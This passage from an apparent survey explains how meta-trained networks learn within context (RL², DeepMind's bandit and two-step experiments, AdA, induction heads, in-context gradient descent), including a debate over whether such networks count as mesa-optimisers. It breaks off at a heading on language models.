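Researchers trained the networks in these experiments with a model-free method, which makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. A model-based method predicts where each action will lead and uses those predictions to choose. Neuroscientists use the two-step task to tell the two methods apart.

In the DeepMind version, move 1 leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and move 2 has the opposite odds. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better room is chosen at random for each episode. Suppose the agent makes move 1, lands in room B, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner will tend to repeat move 1 because it was rewarded. A model-based learner will switch to move 2, which leads to room B more often.

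The trained network switched, which by the usual standards of neuroscience meant that model-free training had produced a model-based learner. The researchers doubted this reading and suspected that the network was still model-free but represented its situation in a more useful way. The odds of reaching each room were the same in every episode, so the weights could have stored a direct rule, such as "after a reward in room B, make move 2", which produces the same choices without looking ahead. The experiment shows that the inner procedure can behave differently from the method that trained it, but it can't establish that the network plans.

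The team also adapted an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1949 gave monkeys repeated choices between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After much practice with different pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to know which object to choose. In the team's version, the network chose between two photographs on a simulated screen by turning its view towards one. One photograph earned a reward and the other a penalty, and their left-right positions varied. With photographs not used in training, the best networks chose at random on the first trial and correctly from the second trial on, even if their first choice had been wrong.

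This is good evidence of learning within the sequence, since the weights held no information about which new photograph would be rewarded. But it is narrow evidence, because the rule that one of two pictures is always rewarded never changed. Training was also unreliable. With the best settings, 43% of training runs with a two-layer LSTM reached the maximum score, compared with 26% with a single layer.

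### Slow learning that produces fast learning

In the same year, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently developed nearly the same method in *RL²*. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) call it the first landmark among learners that adapt through memory in their survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The name stands for reinforcement learning squared, because the outer and inner loops are both reinforcement learning algorithms. The network keeps its memory between attempts at the same task and loses it only when the task changes.

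Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandits with up to 50 arms. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 problems for some of their settings.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
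| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² performed about as well as the best algorithms except in the longest and largest problem. To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins method, and it then performed as well as that method. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but training it by reinforcement learning had not produced it. The pattern was similar in random problems with ten states and five actions, where RL² beat every comparison method when it had ten attempts at each problem but fell behind several of them when it had 100.

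In their navigation experiment, an agent had to find a target in a maze, seeing only the view in front of it. The maze and the target stayed the same for two attempts, so a good agent would explore on the first and go straight to the target on the second. Training used 1,000 combinations of maze and target position, and the test used 1,000 others. The average successful path fell from 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second. In larger mazes than any in training, it fell from 180.1 to 151.8.

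The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. Further attempts did not shorten its route, and the average path in small mazes rose slightly to between 42 and 44 steps. Training had allowed only two attempts per maze, so it had never rewarded the agent for refining its route beyond the second. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

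Duan and colleagues treat training on many tasks as a single problem in which the agent cannot observe which task it faces, an idea they trace to control theory in 1960. Some critics hold that ordinary reinforcement learning theory therefore already explains how the agent adapts.

### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

Several of the DeepMind researchers, including Wang and Kurth-Nelson, later proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) that brains work in a similar way. In the standard account, the chemical messenger dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. In their account, dopamine does this slowly, over many tasks, which trains the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to become a second learning system. When the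 animal meets a new task of a familiar kind, the cortex adapts by changing its activity, without needing to change its connections.

The researchers supported this with simulations in which an LSTM stood in for the prefrontal cortex and closely connected regions, and a prediction error like the dopamine signal drove its training. With its weights frozen, the network reproduced results from earlier experiments, including Harlow's one-trial learning and the switching pattern in the two-step task. In a task where monkeys had chosen between two targets with changing payouts, units in the network tracked recent choices and rewards, much as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex had.

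The simulations show that one mechanism could account for many separate findings, but not that it operates in a brain. Showing that would require evidence that the relevant connections stay effectively constant while an animal adapts, and that dopamine had earlier shaped them to make that adaptation possible. Rapid changes in the connections could produce similar behaviour. An LSTM trained by backpropagation is a loose model of cortical tissue, so a match between its units and recorded neurons is suggestive at most.

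### Billions of tasks in one virtual world

The early experiments used narrow families of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), which was trained on a much wider range. AdA acts in XLand, a three-dimensional virtual world that it sees in first person. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent receives a description of the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden, so it has to experiment.

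The training pool contained 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. The agent had one to six trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between trials. Most random tasks were much too easy or too hard to be useful, so an automatic curriculum selected those at the edge of the agent's ability. Agents trained this way did far better than agents trained on a uniform random sample of tasks.

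For the main test, the researchers generated 1,000 tasks from the same distribution, none of which was in the training pool. They gave AdA up to 13 trials per task and recorded its score on the last one. Extra trials raised the score on more than 80% of the tasks. On its first trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only for single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at unfamiliar tasks.

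A second test gave AdA and human players 30 tasks, written by hand to require different kinds of adaptation. In most tasks both improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' did. The players reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. In a task where some pairs of objects led to a dead end, AdA tried different combinations in the early trials, found one that worked, and then carried it out more efficiently.

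Plain recurrent networks did not adapt in this world. A transformer did best, and recurrent networks with attention over stored activations achieved most of its performance. The choice of memory matters much more here than in bandit problems, where an LSTM with 48 units is enough.

The test tasks were new, but they had the same objects, physics and types of rule as AdA's training tasks. AdA's failures are consistent with this limit. People could solve a task that involved using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't, and the researchers note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The experiment is strong evidence of fast learning across a very large family of tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks outside that family.

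### From one world to ten domains

More recent work often trains transformers on recorded behaviour instead of having them collect rewards during training. In Algorithm Distillation, a network learns to predict the next action in records of other agents improving at a task, so it imitates the improvement as well as the actions. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict what an expert would do in a new situation, given a shuffled set of past observations, actions and rewards from the same task.

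*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the second method. Its transformer has 928 million weights and learned from about 710 million recorded steps in 209 tasks. The tasks came from ten domains, including robot arms, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. Another 46 tasks were used only for testing. A 2025 predecessor used Algorithm Distillation and had 15 held-out tasks. It adapted well to its training tasks but performed poorly on unseen ones.

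The researchers scored the model on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for the expert. With 2,500 steps of expert behaviour in its context, it scored 102% on the held-out driving tasks, 100% and 92% in two domains on control systems and buildings, and 78% in another on energy management. These scores measure how well the model imitates an expert who has already solved the task. When it had to rely on its own experience instead of expert examples, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains, but worse in the two with the most varied robot-manipulation tests.

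A model can score well on held-out tasks without learning in context. In seven of the ten domains, expert prompts of 4,000 steps gave about the same results as prompts of 500. On the training tasks in four domains, including driving, the model was close to expert level in its first episode. Its weights may contain a policy that suits most tasks in these domains, which would be zero-shot generalisation.

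The robot-arm tasks provide better evidence. When the researchers moved the goal to positions absent from training, the model reached 85% without any demonstrations. An earlier system, REGENT, scored three points lower after receiving 100 expert episodes. The model's actions also became less varied as its context grew from nothing to 500 steps of expert data. Polubarov and colleagues consider this consistent with posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, because such a learner should vary its actions less as it becomes more certain of the task.

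The researchers did not compare the model with agents trained through live trial and error, such as RL², so it is unclear how it ranks among in-context reinforcement learners. They also acknowledge that it is worse at exploring than at using information it is given. The model cannot work in an entirely new domain without more training, because each group of tasks with the same format of observations and actions has its own input and output networks. A robot with a different set of sensors and joints would need new ones.

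## Is adapting to observations the same as running a learning algorithm?

The bandit and maze networks improved within an episode while their weights stayed fixed. In 2020, some AI safety researchers took this as a sign that training had produced a second learning algorithm that nobody designed. Others replied that playing these games well requires reacting to what has happened so far, so the result was no surprise.

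### A dispute about surprise

Adam Scholl started the discussion with a summary of an interview with Matthew Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and a co-author of the bandit experiments. In Botvinick's account, the group trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks without planning to build a meta-learner, and a second learning algorithm appeared in the networks' activity anyway. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, argue that this happens under three conditions:

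- The system has memory.
- Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights.
- It trains on a sequence of related tasks.

They consider each condition well established and present the combined effect as their contribution. Scholl took the account as tentative evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for options that score well on some internal objective.

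Reinforcement learning, one of the three conditions, isn't necessary. Younger and colleagues got a similar result in 2001 by training on correct answers, so the effect was less new than the anecdote suggests. The three conditions aren't quite sufficient either, because the network must also receive its own rewards as input. Without them, the DeepMind network did no better than chance.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory. The player can't see the slot machines' payout rates, a condition called partial observability, so the best choice depends on the history of play. A good player acts differently after ten rewards in a row from one machine than after ten failures. Successful training produces something close to the best policy, so the trained network will base its choices on past rewards. Shah compared this to a network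 that plays the video game Pong and uses the ball's position to decide how to move.

Shah didn't object to the word "learning", and thought it reasonable to describe the network either as conditioning on observations or as having a separate learning algorithm. Shah objected to readers changing their views about what happens inside networks because of a result they could have predicted. A policy that stores good responses can make the same choices as one that generates options, scores them and picks the best, so choices alone provide almost no evidence about whether the network searches.

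Scholl answered that it was hard to imagine an agent finding its way through a maze without doing something like search. Shah replied that if "search" is defined that broadly, any generally intelligent policy searches by definition, and the experiments still add nothing. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimisation", agreed that the results were not new evidence about models' internal structure.

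Shah's argument correctly identifies the goal of training, but training doesn't always reach it. RL² performed worse than the Gittins index on the largest bandit problem, even though the same kind of network could learn to imitate that method. The theory predicts that a well-trained network will adapt, but not how close to optimal it will be or what procedure it will use. Scholl pointed out that researchers with experience in machine learning had described the effect as new. Shah accepted this as evidence against the claim that specialists would find it obvious.

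### Crude rules that also improve

Nevan Wichers raised a different doubt, that a network could pass the test with a simple heuristic. For example, 90% of the time it could choose the picture that brought the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise choose a picture at random.

An even simpler rule for two slot machines is to stay with a machine after a reward and switch after a failure. Suppose machine A pays 80% of the time and machine B pays 50%. If the player starts at random, the probability of choosing A is 50% on the first pull, 65% on the second and about 70% on the third. It never exceeds 71.4%, because the player leaves A whenever it fails. The player's choices improve with experience, although each one depends only on the last pull.

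The writer Gwern Branwen answered that a rule of this kind is suboptimal, and that researchers had evidence of something better. On their account, the networks' activations track the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution, which a fairly simple decision rule can then use. The DeepMind network's scores support part of this answer, although they don't show how the network achieved them. The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling over 100 pulls. The stay-or-switch rule could not achieve this because its losses keep growing at a constant rate.

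### The lookup table

A table could list the arm that the best player would pull next for every possible history of a slot-machine game. A program that looked up the current history in this table would make better choices as the game went on, although the table never changes. The program would pass the frozen-weight test, and it would satisfy Kirsch and colleagues' definition of a learning algorithm because its performance improves with more examples. But it would only be looking up choices that were all worked out before the game began.

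A network of modest size can't contain this table. Each pull has four possible outcomes, since the player chooses one of two arms and either receives a reward or doesn't. The table therefore needs about 366 billion rows for a game of 20 pulls and more than 10⁵⁹ for a game of 100. The DeepMind LSTM had roughly ten thousand weights and trained on two million pulls, so its training covered only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. It must treat many histories alike, but how it groups them is an open question.

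If the arms are independent, an ideal player can group histories by four numbers, the counts of rewards and failures from each arm. In a 20-pull game, this reduces the 366 billion histories to 8,855 situations. After each pull, the player adds one to the appropriate count. This step works for a game of any length, whereas the table needs a new row for every longer history.

Success on unseen tasks is weaker evidence against a table than it may appear, because the full table lists every history that any pair of payout rates can produce, including pairs not used in training. Longer games are a better test, because a table for 20 pulls has no row for the 21st choice, while the counts can keep growing.

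The stored state must also affect the network's choices. A network could hold accurate counts in its activations but choose actions in some other way. To test whether the network uses the counts, an experimenter has to change them and check whether its choices change accordingly.

### Matching the network's states to the optimal ones

Mikulik and colleagues tested for what computer scientists call simulation by translating between the states of LSTMs and Bayes-optimal agents. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first, so that when both receive the same inputs, their states continue to correspond and their outputs match.

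A machine that counts heads and tails can simulate one that stores the whole sequence of flips, because each sequence translates to one pair of counts. The storing machine can't simulate the counting one, because several sequences can share the same counts and a translation can't match one pair of counts to all of them. Two machines are equivalent only if each can simulate the other, so these two are not equivalent.

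An LSTM's states are vectors of continuous values, so the researchers tested for approximate simulation. They trained the translating network on 500 episodes and measured its errors on 500 new ones. The optimal agent simulated the trained LSTM almost perfectly.

To test the reverse, the researchers translated the optimal agent's state into the main directions of variation in the LSTM's memory, set every other direction to its average value, and checked what the LSTM would output. In the examples they plotted, the outputs resembled the optimal ones, but in some tasks the errors were not negligible.

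This is some evidence that the matching part of the memory affects the output, and that other parts do too. The causal test is limited, because the researchers measured only the output from each implanted state. They did not let the LSTM continue from there, so they didn't check whether it would update the state correctly.

The difference between the two directions also doesn't show whether the trained LSTMs compress their histories, because a machine that stored every history and gave optimal answers would show the same difference. The number of dimensions doesn't settle this either, because it is similarly low in untrained LSTMs. Two to four main dimensions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained LSTMs' states and 93% to 98% in the untrained ones.

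Longer episodes provide better evidence against a stored table. The LSTMs trained on 20-step episodes still performed well when episodes lasted 30 steps. Ten networks trained from different starting weights behaved differently at first but converged on nearly the same Bayes-optimal behaviour, as the theory predicts.

The researchers also trained networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. When the window was as long as the episode, performance recovered almost completely on some tasks but had levelled off on others. Access to the full history is therefore not always enough for a network to learn to use it well.

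The training objective also influences which procedure emerges. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes average reward, so it is indifferent between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 10 points or nothing. It also treats unknown odds as if they were known, so if it considers heads and tails equally likely, it values a single bet on a coin of unknown bias the same as a bet on a fair coin. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training procedure and produced agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. This supports Shah's approach of predicting an agent's behaviour from what its training rewards.

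### Different paths to the same answer

Two learners may reach the same answer in different ways. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Neil Rabinowitz compared the order in which two kinds of networks learn the parts of a task. Ordinary networks learned a single task by changing their weights, while LSTMs meta-trained on many related tasks learned a new one with their weights frozen.

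One task was to learn a linear rule that turns two input numbers into two output numbers. Such a rule stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. Earlier work had shown that deep networks learn the most stretched directions first. After each example, Rabinowitz paused the LSTM and tested it separately on 100 different inputs, each following the same earlier examples. The answers showed which rule the LSTM was applying at that point.

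The second task was to learn a curve made of five waves with different frequencies. In the third, the network faced five situations in random order, each with a different correct action. The correct action earned a reward 80% of the time, and the other four earned one 20% of the time.

| Task | Parts compared | Extra time for ordinary learner | Extra time for meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
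| Linear rule | Directions whose stretch differs by a factor of 50 | 9 times as long for the weaker one | 1.05 times |
| Curve | Highest and lowest frequency | 6.4 times as long for the highest | 1.5 times |
| Five situations | Last and first situation learned | About 400 times as long for the last | 4.3 times |

In the third task, the ordinary learner shared some weights across all situations. Learning the right action for one situation therefore made it more likely to take that action in the others, where that action was wrong, and so it tried the alternatives less often. Using a separate network for each situation reduced the factor from about 400 to 2 for the ordinary learner, but only from 4.3 to 3.9 for the LSTM. The correct action for each situation had been drawn independently during the LSTM's training, so that training did not reward repeating an action in one situation because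 it had worked in another.

Like Bayesian inference, the LSTM learned all parts of the first two tasks at roughly the same time. When Rabinowitz trained the same kind of LSTM on only one regression problem, it learned the parts in stages, as the ordinary network did, so the architecture was not the reason for the earlier result.

The LSTM's failures also reflected its training. It did not fully learn linear rules that stretched their inputs more than almost all the rules in its training did. When Rabinowitz increased the scale of the training rules, the range it could learn increased too. Another LSTM, trained only on curves made from the three highest frequencies, did not fit other frequencies at all. A Bayesian learner behaves the same way if its prior gives those other frequencies zero probability.

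These results make it unlikely that the LSTM runs a faster version of the gradient descent used to train deep networks. They don't rule out gradient descent on a simpler model, such as a single layer of weights, which would learn every direction at the same rate given the inputs used in the linear task. The results also describe only the LSTM's outputs, and a lookup table of Bayesian answers would produce the same outputs as Bayesian inference.

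### Three kinds of claim

The claim that a network "runs a learning algorithm" can be about its behaviour, its procedure or its internal parts, and each version needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The network performs better after more observations, with its weights fixed | A frozen-weight test on new tasks, and a control that removes or shuffles the feedback |
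| Algorithmic | The network follows a particular procedure, such as updating counts | A better match to that procedure than to its rivals in errors, order of learning and longer sequences, plus internal states that correspond to its steps |
| Mechanistic | Particular activations and weights carry out the procedure | Experiments that change those parts and produce the effects the procedure predicts |

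The behavioural claim is enough for some purposes. *Meta-learned models of cognition* bases a research programme in psychology on the finding that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. A model of this kind can help predict people's choices even if the brain produces them by other means. Likewise, a safety test that finds an AI system lacks some ability is less reassuring if the system can acquire that ability from its observations, whatever procedure it uses.

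The claim that a network searches is algorithmic, or mechanistic if it also identifies the parts involved. To support it, researchers would need to find several options and their scores in the network's activations before it acts. They would then need to raise the score of a rejected option and check whether the network chooses it instead. Finding accurate counts in the activations would not be enough, because a network can keep counts and apply a fixed rule to them without comparing options.

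## Which algorithms have been found inside trained networks?

The clearest mechanistic findings come from transformers small enough for researchers to analyze in detail. Some of these networks copy earlier patterns, some count which item tends to follow which, and some fit a line to examples with a step of gradient descent. Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to large language models.

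### Copying what came next

An induction head completes a pattern that has already appeared in the context. After A B C A, it makes B a more likely next item, because B followed A the first time. The work takes two attention heads in different layers. (A layer usually runs several attention operations side by side, and each one is a head.)

1. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each item into the position after it. The position of B now also holds a record that A came before it.
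2. In the later layer, the induction head starts from the final A and searches for a position with a record of a preceding A. It finds the position of B.
3. The induction head copies B from that position and raises its probability as the next item.

The second head needs the output of the first, so an ordinary transformer with one layer can't form this circuit. The procedure is the same for any A and B, and it works on random strings that never occurred in training. It is therefore a rule for using the context rather than a stored table of common word pairs.

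Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models over the course of training and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) in a narrow window early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. In one-layer models, induction heads never formed and the difference stayed small.

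As expected, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads might form at the same time as in-context learning improves because a third change causes both. For example, the models might have learned at this point to combine layers in general, which would help other mechanisms as well as induction heads. To test whether induction heads were responsible, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key at the position before it, which supplies the first step of the induction circuit without an extra layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual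 heads from trained models and found that, in small models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not remove attention heads from its full-scale models, so its evidence for them is mostly correlational. It also had only about 15 training snapshots for the large models, so two changes appearing at the same time is weaker evidence that they are linked. The paper suggests that large models use a looser version of the induction circuit, which matches similar items as well as identical ones. Its measure of in-context learning is also broad. A model that has picked up the names and subject of a text will predict its later words better, even if it can't learn a new task from examples.

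### Counting transitions

Copying a single earlier case works badly when the same item has been followed by different items. In the string A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once. A statistical induction head attends equally to all three positions that come after an A and averages what it finds there, so it predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) found such heads in transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the next item's probabilities depend only on the current item. Each sequence came from a different random chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the context. During training, the networks first gave every item the same probability, then predicted each item by how often it had appeared in the context. In the string above, this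 second method gives A a probability of 4/7, although A never follows itself. The networks then switched quickly to counting how often each item had followed the current one. The researchers found signs that the simpler method may delay the better one.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the resulting predictions as close to those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which also uses transition counts but combines them with a prior. If the prior treats every set of probabilities for the item after A as equally likely, the predictor adds one to each count, as Laplace's formula does for coins. After the string, it gives B a probability of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6.

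### Fitting a rule to examples

Copying and counting depend on items that have appeared before. A network that has to give a number for an entirely new input needs a rule that connects inputs with outputs. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, made this into a standard test. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on prompts of the form

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_query

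Each prompt used a new list of 20 coefficients, w, throughout. Each input x was a list of 20 random numbers, and each output was y = w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x.

The natural comparison is least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With 20 examples, it can solve for all 20 coefficients exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while always answering zero gives an error of about 1. Averaging the outputs of the nearest examples did far worse.

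The transformer can't have reached this accuracy by memorising coefficients. Training included 32 million coefficient lists, and picking the best one for each new prompt would still have given an error of about 0.2. In another run, training used only 10,000 different lists, and picking the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5, but the transformer was about as accurate as before.

Garg and his co-authors also trained transformers on harder families of functions. One transformer learned small neural networks from examples about as accurately as gradient descent on a network of the same design. Another learned new decision trees from 100 examples, while standard tree-learning algorithms could not learn them from the same data. All of this is evidence about behaviour, which doesn't by itself show which algorithm a transformer uses, because many different procedures arrive at the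 least-squares answer.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

One candidate is gradient descent on a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Take the squared error of a linear model with coefficients w on the examples in the context:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If all the coefficients start at zero, the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, and one step of size η gives

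w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for the query is then

w·x_query = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

Attention can compute this sum. The example inputs are the keys, their labels are the values, and the new input is the query. The match score between a key and the query is xᵢ·x_query, and the layer adds up the labels weighted by these scores. Standard attention first turns the scores into proportions with an operation called softmax, which linear attention omits. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives explicit weights with which one linear attention layer performs this step. The paper's loss also divides by the number of examples, which only rescales η.

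Suppose the true coefficients are (2, 3) and η = 1. The example inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the labels 2 and 3. For the query (1, 1), both match scores are 1, so the prediction is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, which is correct.

Now replace the second input with (1, 1), whose label is 5. The match scores with the same query are 1 and 2, so the prediction is 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 12. The right answer is still 5, the label of the second example, but a single gradient step does not look up stored answers. The two inputs overlap in their first entry, so the step counts some of the same evidence twice.

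More layers can take more steps. Each layer subtracts what the linear model already predicts from every label, and the next layer applies the same formula to the remaining errors. The step size matters, because a second step with η = 1 would move the prediction from 12 to −7. With η = 0.5, the predictions after one to five steps are 6, 4.25, 4.88, 4.75 and 4.84, slowly approaching 5.

Preconditioning corrects for the overlap directly. The matrix H = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ records how the inputs overlap, and in this example

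H = [2 1; 1 1] and H⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the query (1, 1) by H⁻¹ gives (0, 1). The match scores become 0 and 1, and the prediction is 2 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. A single step now gives the least-squares answer, but the network has to compute the effect of H⁻¹ from the context first.

### From possible weights to trained ones

The derivation is a proof by construction, and researchers need other evidence to find out what training produces.

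| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof by construction | Some set of weights carries out the procedure | Whether training finds those weights |
| Matching outputs | The network gives nearly the same answers as the procedure | Whether it reaches them in another way |
| Probing | Someone can read a quantity that the procedure needs from the activations | Whether the network uses that quantity |
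| Causal intervention | Changing a component changes the answers as the procedure predicts | Whether other networks work the same way |

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples and ten numbers per input, then tested it on 10,000 new problems. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient descent step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched those constructed to perform this step, and a layer using the average of the two sets performed equally well. The trained layer and gradient descent failed to the same degree when the inputs were larger than those in training.

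This is about as direct as such evidence gets, but it concerns a very limited network. A linear attention layer can only add and multiply its inputs, which rules out most other algorithms. The result also depends on the training data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict sequences will learn to perform one gradient step if the first items of the sequences satisfy a certain condition. That step recovers the true pattern only under a stronger condition.

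Ordinary transformers can implement a wider range of algorithms. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that they can carry out a gradient step or update an exact regression solution one example at a time. The researchers then tested trained transformers on problems where different algorithms give different answers. For instance, the coefficients (5, 0), (2, 3) and (2.5, 2.5) fit a single example with input (1, 1) and label 5 equally well. The usual least-squares method gives (2.5, 2.5) because the sum of its squares is smallest. When there were too few examples to determine the coefficients, the trained transformers consistently agreed with this method.

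With noisy labels, the transformers' answers matched ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. If the noise has half the variance of the coefficients, the best estimate from the same example is (2, 2), which predicts 4 for an input whose noisy label was 5. As the noise and the spread of the coefficients changed, the penalty that best matched the transformer's answers was always the Bayes-optimal one. These results agree with the theory that training on many tasks leads towards Bayes-optimal prediction.

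The algorithm that best described a model also depended on its depth. One gradient step described one-layer transformers better than the other candidates did, though not well. Ridge regression best described models with two to four layers, and least squares best described those with eight or more. In preliminary probing experiments, the researchers recovered the estimated coefficients from late-layer activations, which suggests that the network represents a fitted model. However, they needed nonlinear probes, which provide weaker evidence than simple linear probes because they can do some of the computation themselves.

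### Faster than gradient descent

Plain gradient descent does not describe deeper networks well. von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with several linear attention layers beat the same number of gradient steps. The match improved when they used a variant they called GD++, which changes the inputs before each step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

Here X holds the example inputs as columns, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small tuned number. The operation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so it partly preconditions them. The fit was almost perfect, but for a five-layer network the researchers had to tune a step size and a γ for every layer, and these ten adjustable numbers make a close fit easier to achieve. Networks with standard softmax attention matched gradient descent less closely.

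Fu, Chen, Jia and Sharan (2023) argue in *Transformers learn higher-order optimization methods for in-context learning* that transformers learn methods that use more than the gradient. The best known is Newton's method, which also uses how quickly the gradient changes. For a linear model, the matrix H from the worked example contains that information, and one full Newton step gives the least-squares answer. If they are right, the deeper networks are not doing gradient descent, though they would still be improving an internal estimate from layer to layer.

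The early experiments gave the network a ready-made list of inputs and labels. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict the next state of a changing system in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). In the simplest case, each state was the previous one multiplied by a matrix that stayed fixed within a sequence but differed between sequences. To learn the matrix by regression, a network first has to pair each state with its successor. Linear probes recovered the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. The first layer was therefore copying each state to the next position, as the first head of an induction circuit does with tokens.

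The later layers could then either find the most similar past state and copy its successor, as an induction head does, or estimate the matrix by regression. Copying gets much harder as the states contain more numbers, because close matches become rare. It also relies on softmax to pick out the best match. The researchers trained linear attention to imitate each layer's softmax attention, then replaced the attention in one layer at a time. When the states contained enough numbers, the substitutes worked almost as well in every layer except the first, so the later layers were probably not retrieving single matches.

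Other evidence pointed to regression with preconditioning. Linear probes for the next state and the preconditioned current state became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts. As context length grew, the error of a seven-layer softmax transformer fell almost exactly as much as the error of seven steps of an optimiser that the researchers had constructed. They had tuned that optimiser to perform as well as possible rather than to imitate the transformer, so this match is more convincing than the one with GD++. They call the learned procedure a mesa-optimiser because training produced it.

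When the researchers gave the networks regression examples as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the first layer paired all neighbouring values, including the unrelated y₁ and x₂, and the error rose briefly before falling. Ordinary least squares showed the same brief rise when the researchers fitted it to the same pairs.

### Choosing the right statistic

A network may need a different summary of the context for problems other than regression. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to decide which of two random sources had produced a new point, given labelled points from both. The best decision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the point under one source divided by its probability under the other.

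In one task, both sources were centred on zero but had different spreads. For example, if the points are single numbers and the sources have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the point 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely under the first source, while the point 3 is about 18 times as likely under the second. Only the distance from zero matters, so −3 gives the same ratio as 3. The transformer chose correctly 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an ideal classifier that knew the true spreads.

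In the other task, the sources had the same spread but different centres, and the transformer scored 78.3% against the ideal classifier's 84.6%. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because the ideal classifier again knew the true parameters, which can't be inferred exactly from a limited context. But when the centres lay further from zero than in training, the correlation between the transformer's outputs and the true likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57, so the transformer had apparently learned an approximation that suited its training range.

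Activity inside the network also differed between the two tasks. Heads in the first layer already pushed towards the final decision when the centres differed, but only heads in the second layer did so when the spreads differed. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the network takes a quick vote in the first case and computes an intermediate quantity, such as the squared distance from zero, in the second. They describe this evidence as correlational.

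### Do language models use gradient descent?

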